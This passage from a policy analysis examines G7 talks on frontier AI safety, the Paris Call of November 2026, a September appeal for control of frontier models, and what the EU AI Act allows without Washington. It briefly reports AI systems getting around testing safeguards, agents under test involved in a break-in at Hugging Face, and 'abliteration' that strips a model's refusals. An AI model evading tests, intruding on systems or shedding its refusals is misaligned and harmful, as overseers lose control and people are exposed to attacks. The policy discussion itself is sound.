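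Divisions within the administration cannot be the whole explanation, because it still approved the May declaration, the Carolina Principles and the Chinese channel. The channel may have differed from the French plan in having a sponsor in the cabinet. According to Berkowitz, Bessent concentrated on it during the talks before the summit. No American of his rank seems to have backed the French plan in public. That is only modest evidence that the plan had no sponsor, but proposals without one often stall in a divided government even if few people oppose them.

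In June, Helberg said the administration had not yet "adjudicated" how far to coordinate with partners. If that was still true in October, the "evaluation" behind the request to wait may have been an unfinished argument inside the government.

### Waiting for the American presidency of the G7

The last possible explanation is that the United States may have preferred to start from its own proposal, since it takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, ten weeks after the October meeting. This is an inference from the timing, and there is no public sign that any American official gave it as a reason.

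The G20 shows how Washington can use a presidency to advance its AI policy. In the year the United States held the presidency, the G20's innovation ministers adopted a text close to American policy, and a White House official said the administration would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The French plan also already had an American alternative. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all argued for US-led cooperation on AI, and Canada supported the coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed, according to The Next Web. A high-level group on French terms might have interfered with that alternative, since the United States would have had to run another country's project for most of the group's first year.

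But the approaching presidency was also a reason to accept. A government that disliked the group could have signed in October, then set a narrow agenda from January or called no meetings at all. France would have had little power to stop it. Refusing lost the administration some goodwill among allies whose consent it will need for any G7 statement in 2027. The request to wait for results would also be odd if the presidency was the motive, since the Americans could have offered to take up the subject the following year.

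If this was the real reason, the request to wait was a pretext, though a mild one, and the objections to the plan's design would still stand. If the American agenda for 2027 includes a proposal for a US-led forum on testing or incidents, that would suggest Washington objected mainly to French leadership. An agenda without frontier safety would point to Washington's dislike of regulation instead.

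## What did France and the other members do next?

Le Hénanff told French senators on 4 November that France regretted the American refusal and would carry on "as Europeans". She also proposed resuming the G7 talks in December, but in Κουνέλη's account of the hearing, she gave no date and did not say whether the United States had agreed to take part.

### The December talks

By 5 December there was no public sign that the talks had taken place or been scheduled. Officials may have met privately, and France could still call a meeting before its presidency ended on 31 December.

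France hosted another G7 meeting on AI around that time, separate from the safety talks. It covered competition in the key inputs into AI, which usually means chips, computing power and data, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 December 2026.

The G7 foreign ministers also met in Paris, on 9 and 10 November, and all seven approved a joint declaration. The long passages on Ukraine and Iran in *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2026) do not mention AI. But the declaration shows that the United States signed a detailed G7 text on two wars and sanctions, negotiated under the French presidency, less than a week after Le Hénanff's testimony. Its refusal in October was therefore about the subject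 or the particular text, not about joint statements in general.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

France's main response came outside the G7. On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty leaders, AI executives and researchers, at the Élysée Palace and by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

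Six governments signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada noted that the text was still open to new endorsements. By the next morning, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four of the seven G7 members had now signed, but Germany, Italy and the United States had not. This was not what Le Hénanff had meant by moving forward "as Europeans", since only three of the nine governments belong to the EU and the European Commission is not on the list.

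The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) repeats, in almost the same words, a central argument from the October chair's statement that frontier models cross borders, so their opportunities and risks are "inherently global". But the signatories promised more than the G7 ministers had discussed. Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

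Developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of altering a downloadable model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The American review framework reportedly doesn't cover downloadable models.

The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely incident information between companies and governments, and among governments. They also saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". This wording is probably what remained of the high-level group, and it is even weaker than the October text, which described a group and gave it a purpose.

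OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. France therefore got from some American companies a few of the promises it could not get from their government. The promise on outside testing is loose, since developers agree to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That wording would let them keep giving American testers the first look at a new model, as the White House had asked in September.

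CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call was too weak. Stanciuc pointed out that it set no shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. The criticism is fair, since the signatories set up no body to check whether anyone keeps these promises. But the same was true of the French plan for the G7, and fewer companies would probably have backed a stricter text.

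### Where the other members stand

None of the other five members seems to have publicly endorsed or rejected the high-level group. Le Hénanff's remark that the United States would not issue a statement "with the other six countries" could suggest the rest were ready to sign. But she had been seeking their commitment to the group, and Κουνέλη does not quote her saying they had given it.

Japan came closest to taking a position. Its minister, Fujii, offered help with risk assessment and information sharing at the October meeting. According to 春夏冬, Fujii also said Japan would use the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process to spread the G7's values and would work on trustworthy AI with like-minded and developing countries. All three offers build on work Japan already does. Japan seems to support the group's tasks without having committed to a new body to carry them out.

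Canada had its own, more ambitious idea, the technology stability board. It also signed the Paris Call on the first day, so it is probably the member most likely to accept a new arrangement, although it might prefer its own design to the French one.

The British government also signed the Paris Call. It has more to offer a G7 group on frontier AI safety than any other member except the United States, because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. It also has a reason to want one, since the White House's September request would put the institute behind American testers. However, these facts don't establish Britain's position on the French plan.

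Germany's and Italy's positions are less clear. Both had approved the G7 ministers' declaration in May and attended the October meeting, but neither had signed the Paris Call by 10 November, and no reason is on record. But Germany had already signed an appeal that went further than the French plan.

### The September appeal

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched that appeal on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. It warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, the count was 21 countries plus the European Commission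 (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

The leaders wanted the most advanced models to remain under human control. They asked for more openness from companies, mandatory safety tests before release, and independent evaluations. They also proposed looking into an international oversight mechanism to define common standards and help governments share information about incidents. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* names Germany, Canada, Spain and the Netherlands among the signatories. France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and China were not signatories at launch.

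France's missing signature looks odd, because the proposed mechanism would have done much of what France wanted from the G7. Le Hénanff had not commented on it by 23 September, and Le Monde Informatique warns against treating the lack of a signature as opposition. No French official seems to have given a reason.

One possible reason is that Le Hénanff needed American support for the high-level group, and a call for mandatory testing and international oversight would have made that support harder to get. She held the first of her two ministerial meetings on the group that same month. Canada was in the same talks and signed anyway, which counts against this explanation, but France was the country trying to broker a deal. France may also have preferred to wait for the declaration it was going to host. France cannot have objected strongly to the appeal, because the Paris Call cites it as part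 of the groundwork for cooperation.

Canada is the only G7 country that signed both texts. Germany signed only the September appeal, while France, Japan and Britain signed only the Paris Call. These governments shared some concern about frontier models but had not agreed on a single text or forum for acting on it.

### What Europe can do without Washington

The EU has legal power over companies, which the high-level group would have lacked. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

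The Commission can start by demanding documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

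Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

All this applies to American companies, because the Act covers any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If a model that OpenAI sells in Europe causes a serious incident, the company must tell EU regulators, whether or not the US government has agreed to share information. For such incidents, the three EU countries in the G7 already have part of what France wanted from the high-level group.

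The Commission can use the Act to take a model off the European market, but not to secure access to one. When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two models in June, no European law could have restored access. If the Commission banned a model, the developer would lose a large market, but European hospitals and power companies would also lose a tool they may be using to find flaws in their own systems. The Commission will therefore probably hesitate to use its strongest power against the models that matter most.

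The Act is also less useful before a model's release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so officials should often know that a powerful model is coming. But the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it does not entitle the Commission to test every new model in advance. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved agents that OpenAI was still testing, and lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers a case like that.

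American officials get early access to models under their voluntary review framework, but European officials cannot count on the same access. Sam Altman confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model, and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *EU tech chief*.

The European Commission's planned blueprint for early testing and trusted partner access could help fill these gaps, but in the Axios interview Virkkunen gave no date for it and did not explain how it would work. Its success will depend partly on the American government, which could object to European testers seeing a model early, or use export controls to stop it, even if the developer had agreed. Access for trusted partners is even more clearly an American decision.

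Virkkunen was fairly optimistic that the two sides could find common ground. She told Axios that they often addressed the same safety concerns, though American safeguards came through court cases and state laws instead of one broad act. That may be true of the rules companies face, but similar rules would not tell European officials what American testers have found.

No European law can make the NSA share its classified scores for hacking ability or CAISI send its reports abroad. Although the Commission can ask a company what it knows about an incident, it cannot ask American intelligence agencies who exploited the flaw or whether they have seen the same problem in another company's model.

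The Act also leaves out Britain, Canada and Japan, which are not in the EU and make up half of the G7 members that might want to work together without the United States. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators in other countries only under an agreement that protects it, so sharing a developer's secrets with British or Japanese regulators would take some legal preparation.

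### Could six members go ahead alone?

The other six members do not need American permission to set up a group, appoint senior officials to it and hold calls. They could not call it a G7 body, but that would matter little for sharing warnings.

The G7 has also recorded an American exception in a joint text before. At the Taormina summit in May 2017, during Trump's first term, the United States was reviewing its climate policy, and the leaders' joint communiqué said it was not in a position to join the consensus supporting the Paris Agreement. The other six members and the EU reaffirmed their commitment to the agreement. Five days after the summit, Trump announced that the United States would leave it.

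In 2017, as in October 2026, Washington said that it had to finish its own review first. This is only one case, on a different subject, so it is weak evidence of how the AI evaluation will end. It shows that six members can take a position without waiting for the seventh, but in 2017 the Americans had accepted the wording. By Le Hénanff's account, they would not join any statement in 2026, so the six would have had to publish theirs separately.

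A group of six would be useful. Britain could contribute test results, and the EU countries could contribute what developers report under the AI Act, once the necessary agreements were in place. Japan knows the Hiroshima reports well. If a model helped someone attack banks in several countries, the six could compare what they saw in their own networks without American help.

A group without the United States would still lack the most important information in many cases, because most of the leading developers are American, and so are the agencies that see their models first. It would often learn of a dangerous ability only after release, unless a company chose to warn it. The Paris Call makes such a warning somewhat more likely from the companies that signed. A separate group might also annoy Washington enough that it would share less through existing channels. Britain and Canada would then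 lose more than they gained, given their close intelligence ties with the United States.

This may be why France did not publicly propose a group of six in October. It issued a chair's statement, which leaves room for the Americans to join later, and then turned to a wider set of countries and companies.

### The American presidency in 2027

From 1 January 2027 the United States will call the G7's meetings and write the first drafts of its texts. The October chair's statement does not bind the United States. American officials could leave the high-level group off the agenda without rejecting it again, and the French plan would then lapse unless another member revived it.

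The other members could still raise the subject at any meeting, or ask for a passage on incidents in return for supporting something Washington wants, but they could not schedule a ministers' meeting on it the way Le Hénanff had twice in the autumn.

Britain may try the G20, whose presidency it takes over from the United States in 2027. The British government wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Britain would then control the agenda in a group that includes all seven G7 countries, but the G20 also works by consensus, so the United States could block a text there as well. The G20 might be a reasonable place to discuss common testing standards, but because China and Russia are members, the G7 governments are unlikely to use it to tell each other about a newly discovered weakness in a frontier model.
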